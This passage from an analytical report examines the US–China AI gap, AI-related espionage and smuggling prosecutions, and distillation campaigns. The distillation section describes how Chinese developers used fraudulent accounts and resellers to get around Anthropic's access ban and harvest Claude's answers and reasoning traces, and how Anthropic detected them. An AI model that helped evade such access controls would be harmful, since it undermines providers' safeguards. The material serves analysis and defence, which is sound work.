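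*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understated the lag of open models by almost a factor of two. It also noted that tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions private often access Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

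Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those scores may all be accurate, but a company has little reason to publish results from tests on which its model does badly.

Figures for open models are also becoming a poorer substitute for figures for Chinese models, because Alibaba has kept its large Qwen 4 model closed and some American companies publish open models. Every public comparison leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the real American lead may be longer than the measured one. Chinese companies may hold back models too.

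Six to eight months is a better estimate of the gap in general ability in mid-2026 than four, because it comes from held-out tests and stricter criteria for when one model matches another. The gap was smaller on short, well-defined tasks, and lower prices narrow it further for some users. UK AISI gave each model the same amount of text to read and write, not the same budget. One long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the price of one Claude run would buy about 70 DeepSeek runs.

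### Readings from late 2026

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, reported that the American lead had shrunk to a record low of 3%, from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) attributes the figure to scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 3% figure.

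Converting a percentage difference in scores into months requires knowing how quickly scores on that test rise. The difference here also comes from only one benchmark and one Chinese model, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. Bloomberg's analyst cautioned that such rankings shift. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, after American companies released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

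By late November the gap looked wide again. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the index's mix of tests, since Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones. Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article's headline figure of up to nine months is a guess about how far chip shortages and better defences against distillation might widen the gap.

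### What a lag of four or eight months means

One way to express a lag is to compare the length of task that each side's models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a follower *L* months behind can handle tasks 2^(−*L*/4) times as long as the leader's. For example, if the leader can manage 16-hour tasks, a follower four months behind can manage eight-hour tasks, and one eight months behind can manage four-hour tasks.

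The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that Chinese developers follow the same curve as American ones, and that a lag measured on one set of tests carries over to long tasks. The last assumption is the weakest, since GLM-5.2 was further behind on UK AISI's simulated networks than on its short tasks. The result also depends on the doubling time used. If it were seven months, the follower four months behind could manage tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's, and the follower eight months behind could manage tasks a little under half as long.

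A constant lag in months also means a growing difference in task length. Four months later, the leader in the example can manage 32-hour tasks and the closer follower 16-hour tasks. The follower is still four months behind, but the difference has grown from eight hours to 16.

### Computing power

The two countries are probably further apart in computing power than in test scores, but computing power is harder to measure because companies seldom disclose how many chips they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists about 500 large AI computing clusters, with about 75% of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The list covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total performance. It dates from early 2025, before Washington allowed H200 sales to China and before much of the recent American construction. It also sorts clusters by location,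 so China's share excludes the computing power its companies rent abroad.

In more recent figures for individual chips, Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion operations a second for running models, and Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion with half the memory. China could compensate by using more chips, but Qian thinks it is also far behind in the volume of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes inefficient chips easier to run but does not fix the chip shortage.

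Chinese developers have nonetheless done well with less computation. The data Epoch AI published with its May estimate put Kimi K2.5's training at about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and GPT-5's at about 6.6 × 10²⁵, eleven times as many. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier, and the two models' scores on the index were under two points apart. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. If that figure is roughly right, Moonshot needed much less computation than OpenAI to reach a similar score.

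### How a follower caught up

Moonshot's researchers could have achieved that saving with their own methods, published methods, or material taken from an American company, and the score would be the same in each case. Suppose two start-ups in Chengdu both trail Larkspur, the invented American company, by four months. They would occupy the same point on Epoch's chart even if one used the training recipe that Larkspur's engineer copied and the other read the literature and ran its own experiments.

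The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. A model trained on another model's answers might well imitate routine work better than difficult work. But a developer that had too few chips, or that had tuned its model to public benchmarks, could produce a model with the same weakness. Determining how much distillation narrows the gap would require company logs, which record who sent requests to a model.

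Changes in the gap are just as ambiguous. A narrowing gap does not prove theft, because followers can also learn from published work and avoid the leader's mistakes. When the gap widens, American restrictions may not be the cause. Tom's Hardware linked the Chinese models' poor standing in late November partly to tighter rules on renting chips, but those rules took effect only eight days before the article appeared, too late to have held back models that Chinese companies had already trained.

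## Insiders and smuggled chips: court records and sworn testimony

Criminal cases can provide evidence that test scores cannot, because prosecutors have to prove what a particular person took, when and how. The four most important cases for AI concern a Google engineer, a defendant from OpenAI, a chip smuggler in Texas and a computing company in Singapore. The engineer has been convicted of theft and the smuggler of smuggling, but neither conviction required prosecutors to prove that the Chinese state was involved.

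### What the Economic Espionage Act requires

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Section 1831, set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021), applies to anyone who knowingly takes, copies or receives a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. An instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or runs, so a state-owned manufacturer can count as one, but an ordinary private start-up does not. Section 1832 covers theft for anyone's commercial gain.

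| | Section 1831, economic espionage | Section 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who the thief means to benefit | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent (knowing that it will benefit is enough) | Anyone other than the owner, economically |
| Harm to the owner | No requirement | The thief intends it or knows it will happen |
| Longest prison term per count | 15 years | 10 years |
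| Proof that a state gave an order | No requirement | No requirement |

In *United States v. Zheng* (2024), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered the case of Xiaoqing Zheng, who designed turbine seals for General Electric (GE). He and a nephew in China had set up a company there to make similar parts. In July 2018, monitoring software on his work computer recorded him encrypting 40 design files and hiding them inside a picture of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself under the subject line "nice view".

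Prosecutors had a good deal of evidence about the Chinese state's role. In one message, the nephew reported that a provincial committee had approved a "50 million direct investment fund" they had applied for. Zheng had drafted agreements with state universities. He had also drafted a progress report for local leaders, in which he cited China's five-year plan and asked them to give his project special attention. The jury convicted him of one count, conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him of four others and could not agree on the remaining seven. The trial judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

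On appeal, Zheng's lawyers argued that "espionage" means spying that a government sponsors or coordinates, and that prosecutors had proved none. The judges replied that section 1831 mentions foreign governments only as the intended beneficiaries of a theft, so the thief's state of mind is enough. The lawyers also cited a 1996 Senate statement that agencies should not use the section against foreign companies without evidence of government-sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. The judges read this as advice to prosecutors about companies with no real government ties that did not change what the law covers.

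A conviction for economic espionage therefore doesn't establish that any government spied. Zheng's case comes close to state sponsorship, since local officials seem to have funded his business. But none of the messages and contracts the court described shows an official asking for GE's drawings or learning where they came from. At trial, prosecutors used the published five-year plan to argue that Zheng knew the technology would serve the state.

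### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on the data centres that train its AI models. Three years later he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, counts more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The jury had a little over 100 documents to consider.

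The files described how Google builds and runs its AI supercomputers, including its own AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. The software is the more worrying part of what Ding took because it could help anyone who already had a large number of chips, while the hardware documents would be of little use without a leading-edge chip factory.

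The dates later decided much of the case.

| When | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded Google's files to his personal cloud account |
| Around June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of an early-stage company in China |
| Early 2023 | Began founding his own company in China, Zhisuan |
| September and October 2023 | Pursued plans to work with bodies that the Chinese state controls, on the prosecution's evidence |
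| Late 2023 | Applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning |

Ding was fairly open with investors about where his expertise came from. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 Zhisuan document that described experience with Google's computing platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In his application to the Shanghai talent plan, which offers skilled people support to work in China, he said he would help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities by assisting with an AI supercomputer and working with them on custom chips.

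Ding's lawyer Lora Krsulich said in her opening statement that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that being a bad employee was not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). At the end of the trial, another of his lawyers, Grant Fondo, told the jury that prosecutors had no evidence Ding intended to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government. Fondo said Ding had supposedly intended for months to do things that he "never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

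The jurors rejected these arguments in three hours. On 29 January 2026 they convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, with one count of each crime for each category of secret. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI, and Roman Rozhavsky, a senior FBI official, said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". Rozhavsky's claim went further than the verdict. To convict Ding of economic espionage, the jurors had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state or one of its bodies, but they did not have to find that he acted for anyone but himself.

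### Why the judge threw out half the verdict

The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, thought the prosecutors had not proved even the intent. At a hearing on whether to let the verdict stand, he pointed out that they had based the theft charges on the uploads, which ended in April 2023, while their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies came from that September and October. He said it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

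Prosecutors responded that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, when the copying began. They also said the December 2023 download, which came after he had applied to the talent plan, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria replied that they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Fondo agreed, and said the government could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

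On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. He wrote in his order that no rational jury could have concluded beyond reasonable doubt that between May 2022 and April 2023 Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

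The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concluded that the government had "proved a theft and did not prove a state". That is a fair summary, but it makes the ruling sound broader than it was. Chhabria left open whether Ding wanted to help the Chinese government by the end of 2023. If prosecutors had built the charges around the December download, the talent-plan application would have come before the crime and might have been strong evidence of intent. Even then, it would have been evidence only of what Ding hoped to gain from Shanghai's officials, not of what they wanted from him.

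On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The prison term was well below the maximum of ten years on each theft count, but above the standard range of zero to six months reported in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". This seems to conflict with his August ruling, which described the same theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Perhaps he thought that Ding had copied the files methodically but then had little idea how to exploit them. Ding's lawyers said that Zhisuan was defunct by the time of the sentencing.

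Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported in October that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts. If a higher court restores them, the verdict will still be about Ding's intentions.

On 19 October, without waiting for the appeal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used a law from early 2023 that lets the government penalise foreign companies for significant theft of American trade secrets, or for benefiting from it, without first proving a case to a jury. According to the State Department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied having invested in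 Zhisuan and said that nobody had contacted it beforehand. The sanctions took effect without a trial, which could have settled whether MiraclePlus bought a stake.

China's Commerce Ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI came from its own research, investment and open cooperation, and had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Ding's case alone cannot prove or disprove so general a claim. His company failed, and his theft is very little evidence of how DeepSeek or Moonshot built their models.

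Ding acted much like the invented Larkspur engineer who cited the national plan in a grant application. He acted privately and in line with Beijing's aims. His talent-plan application makes the case state-linked, because he was trying to win the government's favour. The reported evidence does not show that any official asked for Google's files or knew that Ding had them, so it does not support calling the case "state-directed".

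### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI, a Saudi national, over a hidden recorder. He has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

A recorder could pick up algorithmic secrets that staff discuss aloud, and monitoring files would not prevent this. Even if prosecutors prove that the recording took place, the defence at trial may resemble Ding's, because a recording of office talk does not necessarily contain trade secrets.

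Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with acting for any state, and his nationality is not evidence that he did, any more than Ding's was. Even a proven link to Saudi Arabia would not add to the case against China. His prosecution is a reminder that American AI companies would need to guard against their own insiders even if China had no AI industry.

### Chip smuggling

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The Justice Department, which announced the pleas that December, said Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and where they were going, and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

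At the same time, the Justice Department alleged that another man in the wider network, in New York, bought chips through intermediaries who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries such as Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then removed Nvidia's labels, put on those of an invented company and listed the chips as ordinary computer parts. The accused had not pleaded guilty, but the allegations explain how such large and expensive goods could leave the country. The buyers had paid for the chips, and the alleged crime was lying about them and shipping them without a licence.

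At a rough market price of about $30,000 per chip, $160 million would buy a little over 5,000 chips. That is enough for a serious research cluster, but less than 1% of the number that American officials approved for sale to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved sales can therefore supply far more chips than a single smuggling ring, even if only some of the approved chips arrived. On the day the Justice Department announced Hsu's plea, President Trump said that he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China. Smuggling H200s remained a crime because a licensed sale, unlike smuggling, gives the government a named buyer and a record of where the chips went.

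In 2026, American prosecutors brought a much larger case, charging a co-founder of Super Micro, a major maker of AI servers, over exports to China. They allege that he and two others arranged the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed many of them on. They also allege that members of the scheme set out non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. The charges are unproven, but if the allegations are true, the scheme was more than 15 times the size of Hsu's. The Next Web reported that prosecutors in Taiwan had detained an Nvidia employee in a separate smuggling investigation.

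Smuggling cases are weaker evidence about the Chinese state than trade-secret cases. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knowingly broke the export rules, but not whether the final buyer was a state body or a private company. The payments to Hsu came from China, which suggests that his customers were Chinese but does not identify them. They might have been private firms that wanted chips their competitors could not get. Without evidence about those customers, Hsu's case proves that chips were diverted for money but does not show whether the state was involved.

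Beijing's policy is mixed evidence on whether it directed the smuggling. Smuggled chips serve its plans for more computing power, but it would be odd for a government that had organised the smuggling to discuss capping H200 imports. Officials might well know about the trade and tolerate it, though none of the evidence against Hsu establishes what they knew.

### Megaspeed and Alice Huang

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. It buys Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out the computing power. The New York Times reported that by October 2025 American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Police in Singapore confirmed that they were looking into the company too. Nvidia said at the time that it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to think any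 chips had been diverted.

The case has since become the most prominent of the four. It concerns contracts worth $13.3 billion, more than 80 times the value of the chips in Hsu's plea. The United States has put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Attention has also turned to Alice Huang, who ran the company, and her dealings with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He testified on 3 December 2026.

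A blacklisting is a much weaker finding than a conviction. To add a company to the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it is or may become involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. They do not have to prove a crime, and the company cannot cross-examine anyone before they act. Officials can therefore stop shipments while an investigation continues, but as a result outsiders usually learn what the government suspects and little about why.

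Testimony carries more weight because a witness who knowingly lies can face prosecution. Jensen Huang is well placed to say what Nvidia sold to Megaspeed, what checks it made and what he and Alice Huang discussed. But he heads a company with billions of dollars at stake, and he has no obvious way of knowing whether a Chinese official ever instructed her. His account is most useful as evidence of what Nvidia did, ideally checked against the company's sales records and emails.

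The claim most relevant to the Chinese state is second-hand. According to a briefing described in the press, Alice Huang had been in contact with Chinese intelligence, but there was no evidence that Beijing had directed her to spy on Jensen Huang. China has denied the accusations. The account deserves less confidence than a document or a named witness because readers cannot see what the contact consisted of or how anyone learned of it.

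If the account is accurate, "contact" could describe an agent reporting to her handler, or a businesswoman answering questions from an officer who approached her because she knew important people in the chip industry. Either would make the case state-linked, but only the first would come close to state direction, and the briefing reportedly found no evidence that she was an agent.

The briefing also leaves open whether Megaspeed supplied Chinese companies with computing power that they could not lawfully buy. That question is separate from whether Beijing sent Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, and evidence on one should not settle the other. Huang could be innocent of spying even if her company broke the export rules. Megaspeed may also have rented out its chips under a reasonable reading of the rules at the time, since Washington left the rules on remote access unclear for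 so long.

### What proof of an order looks like

American prosecutors have proved state direction in court, though in a case about aviation rather than AI. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, recruited experts from Western aviation companies, usually by inviting them to China to give a paid talk at a university. One of them was an engineer at GE Aviation, who began cooperating with the FBI. Xu asked the engineer for specific technical information, then for a list of the files on his work computer, and arranged to meet him in Belgium in 2018. Police arrested Xu there, and Belgium extradited him to the United States. In 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

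The prosecutors in Xu's case had identified an intelligence officer and had messages showing that he requested particular information before the engineer handed anything over. None of the four AI cases has produced such evidence in public. If a future AI prosecution does, that would justify reconsidering how the Chinese state behaves towards American AI companies. For now, Xu's conviction is a good reason to take the possibility of state direction seriously, since a service that recruited turbine engineers would presumably be interested in people who train frontier models.

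### How much weight court records can bear

Court records are the most carefully tested evidence on this subject. The Justice Department and the FBI told the public that Ding had stolen for China. His lawyers could then challenge the evidence, and a judge examined which acts the government had proved and what Ding intended by them. The espionage finding did not stand after that review. The theft finding did, along with details that an intelligence summary would not normally include, such as the months in which he uploaded the files and how he copied them. A guilty plea like Hsu's is less tested because nobody cross-examined the witnesses, but defendants seldom admit to serious crimes they could easily disprove.

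Proving a case this carefully takes a long time. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and a jury convicted him 44 months later. If the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by six to eight months, the industry had advanced several generations before the public heard the evidence. Cases with defendants in China may never finish. Zheng's nephew, whom prosecutors also charged, was still a fugitive there when the appeals court ruled. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company accused over the theft of DuPont's method for making a white pigment, and it cannot bring the case again. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, called the criminal courts "often the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result".

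Walter Liew, an engineer in California who sold the technology to the state-owned Pangang, went to prison for 15 years for economic espionage, so the theft is well established. But the United States could not bring Pangang to a verdict. American courts can rarely reach Chinese state bodies, so the absence of convictions does not prove that those bodies are innocent.

The people who come to trial are also unrepresentative. Ding left the files in a cloud account under his own name and told investors that he could reproduce Google's platform. A trained agent would be more careful, and a researcher who remembers a training method and moves to a rival leaves no files to find, so convictions probably undercount skilled thieves, including any who work for a state. Prosecutors may also be more likely to bring charges when China is involved. In April 2025, before the trial, Chhabria said he "can't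 shake the feeling" that they would not have charged Ding if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, but he let the case proceed. If he was right, thefts for Chinese companies are more likely to reach court than similar thefts for companies elsewhere, and the nationality of the defendants is a poor guide to who is stealing.

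## Copying models through their outputs: company logs and the government advisory

None of those prosecutions dealt with the accusation American AI companies now make most often, that Chinese developers train their models on answers from American models. The companies have detailed evidence because every request to a closed model passes through servers they control or monitor. They make a strong case that several Chinese developers did this on a very large scale. The evidence that this copying explains China's progress is much weaker, and nobody has published evidence that the Chinese state ordered it.

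### How distillation works

Distillation began as a way to make smaller versions of large models. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described it in 2015 while working at Google. Suppose a large model, the teacher, classifies a photograph as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a teapot. A person labelling the photograph would write only "dog", but the teacher's probabilities also show that this dog looks more like a wolf than a teapot. Training adjusts the weights of a smaller model, the student, until its probabilities *q* are close to the teacher's probabilities *p*. In the simplest version, training minimizes −Σ *pᵢ* log *qᵢ*, where *i* runs over the possible answers.

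A customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot do this, because the company sends back text without the full set of probabilities behind each word. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that today's distillation is better described as training on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. In this method, called supervised fine-tuning, a developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to predict them word by word. The most useful answers include a reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before it answers, because the student can learn the method as well as the result. American companies usually hide these traces.

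The teacher can also grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, and training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. A legal memo is harder for a computer to grade than a sum, so a developer can send the student's attempts to the teacher with a marking scheme and train on the marks. The student then learns the teacher's standards without copying its text.

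None of these methods reveals the teacher model's weights. Suppose a start-up in Chengdu has never met the engineer from Larkspur, the invented American company, but buys a million answers from Larkspur's model. A huge number of different sets of weights could produce those same answers, so the start-up cannot work out which set Larkspur uses. It has to train its own model to give similar answers, which requires chips, staff and a fairly good model to start from.

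A distilled model can still outperform the model it was distilled from at some tasks, because its developer can distill from several models and add training of its own. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, tested models on ten hacking scenarios based on unpublished flaws his team had found. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from. The test was small and does not show how much of GLM 5.1's skill came from Claude.

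### What Anthropic found in its logs

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing national security. In February 2026, it announced in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had evaded this ban. They had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each roughly one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. The developers bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and mixed their requests with those of other customers.

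MiniMax mostly wanted examples of Claude writing software and using tools. Moonshot's requests also covered data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and collected its reasoning. It also asked for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

A single request can look harmless. Anthropic spotted the campaigns because near-identical requests, all aimed at the same narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. To work out who had sent them, it compared internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their systems. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, the data matched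 the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions but did not publish the logs behind them, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. Still, the details it published are specific enough that the accused companies could have rebutted them. A match to a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a Chinese internet address, but it is evidence about the researcher's employer. Even the requests about dissidents reveal little about the state's role, because any Chinese developer must satisfy the censors and would find such answers useful whether or not an official knew where they came from.

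By September the reported numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) listed them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, the phone maker Xiaomi and the image-recognition company SenseTime. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. It attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times DeepSeek's total in the February report.

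These counts depend on which traffic Anthropic has identified so far. In June, it told two senators that Alibaba was responsible for 28.8 million exchanges since April, Tom's Hardware reported. Heavy traffic in the following weeks could explain much of the rise to 151 million, or Anthropic may have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

Some developers also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days and showed customers Claude's answers as if they had come from its Kimi model, according to Infobae. DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent users' conversations to Claude too. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in these sessions, and some sensitive material from "state-affiliated actors". It did not say which states. If any of that material was Chinese, a security service directing the campaign is unlikely to have wanted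 an American company to receive it.

The September findings weaken one explanation of who distils and why. Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, argued in Interconnected that independent companies such as Moonshot distilled because they lacked good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write training examples. Xu thought that developers inside large groups such as Alibaba had less need to distil, and he noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it has measured. Xu also denied that distillation was a country-wide effort. It now looks common among leading Chinese developers, but that does not mean anyone coordinated it.

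### The White House memorandum and the joint advisory

The White House took up the companies' complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". Lawfare quotes him as blaming "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China", which gives their location but doesn't identify whom they work for. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, he promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He also acknowledged that lawful distillation was a vital part of building open models, and that models distilled in secret "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

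On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also said that distillation is the "core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", and that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Neither claim was in Anthropic's February announcement.

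### How much "awareness" means

The claim that officials knew about the campaigns is much weaker than a claim that they directed them. The agencies did not allege that any official ordered the campaigns, paid for them or chose their targets. If officials knew and did nothing, that would be knowing tolerance, which would make the campaigns state-linked but not state-directed.

Even that depends on how sure the agencies are and what the officials knew. In American intelligence writing, "likely" conventionally means a probability of 55% to 80%. The agencies gave no evidence for the judgement in the advisory, perhaps because the evidence is secret. They also did not say whether officials knew that the companies used fraudulent accounts, or only that they trained on American models' answers. The training would have been hard to miss, because Chinese researchers publish papers about it.

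The agencies did not say when the Chinese government became aware of the copying. It certainly knew of the accusations by September. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six companies in February, and US Commerce Department officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. It would be more significant if officials had known of the copying in 2024 or 2025, before the Americans complained.

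Reuters looked for signs of state direction in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to put cheap models into factories. In January 2026, eight government agencies backed it in a policy package on AI in manufacturing. But the government documents did not instruct companies to distil American models, and a factory could follow that policy by distilling from Alibaba's Qwen. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies acting on state orders would have less reason to ask. A secret order could still exist, but the published evidence fits private companies pursuing a commercial advantage while officials, at least from the summer of 2026, declined to stop them.

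### Dates that do not fit

Public release dates also show a problem with the advisory's timeline. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, in January 2025. Most of the American models on the list did not exist by then.

| Release date | American models on the agencies' list for R1 and V3 |
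|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 |
| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

The unclear names are probably loose references to GPT-4o mini or to two smaller versions of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

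Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain part of this mismatch. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August and the final form of V3.2 in December. The May update of R1 could have drawn on Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews, and V3.2 on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. If the agencies meant "R1 and V3" to cover every later version, the listed pairs of teacher and student models are possible. But the end date is then wrong, because nobody could have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025. The agencies may have merged separate findings into one list or put the wrong date on it.

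The later versions also do not support the claim about the original R1. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models, but the agencies did not list o1, OpenAI's main reasoning model when R1 appeared in January 2025. At most a few older models on the list could have contributed to the original R1, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were not reasoning models.

The agencies also listed GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, among the models that Moonshot distilled. Training on its answers is not comparable to using Claude through a false account. These errors don't affect Anthropic's findings, which rest on its own logs, but they make it harder to trust the parts of the advisory that outsiders cannot check, including the sentence about the Chinese government.

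### Is distillation the core of Chinese development?

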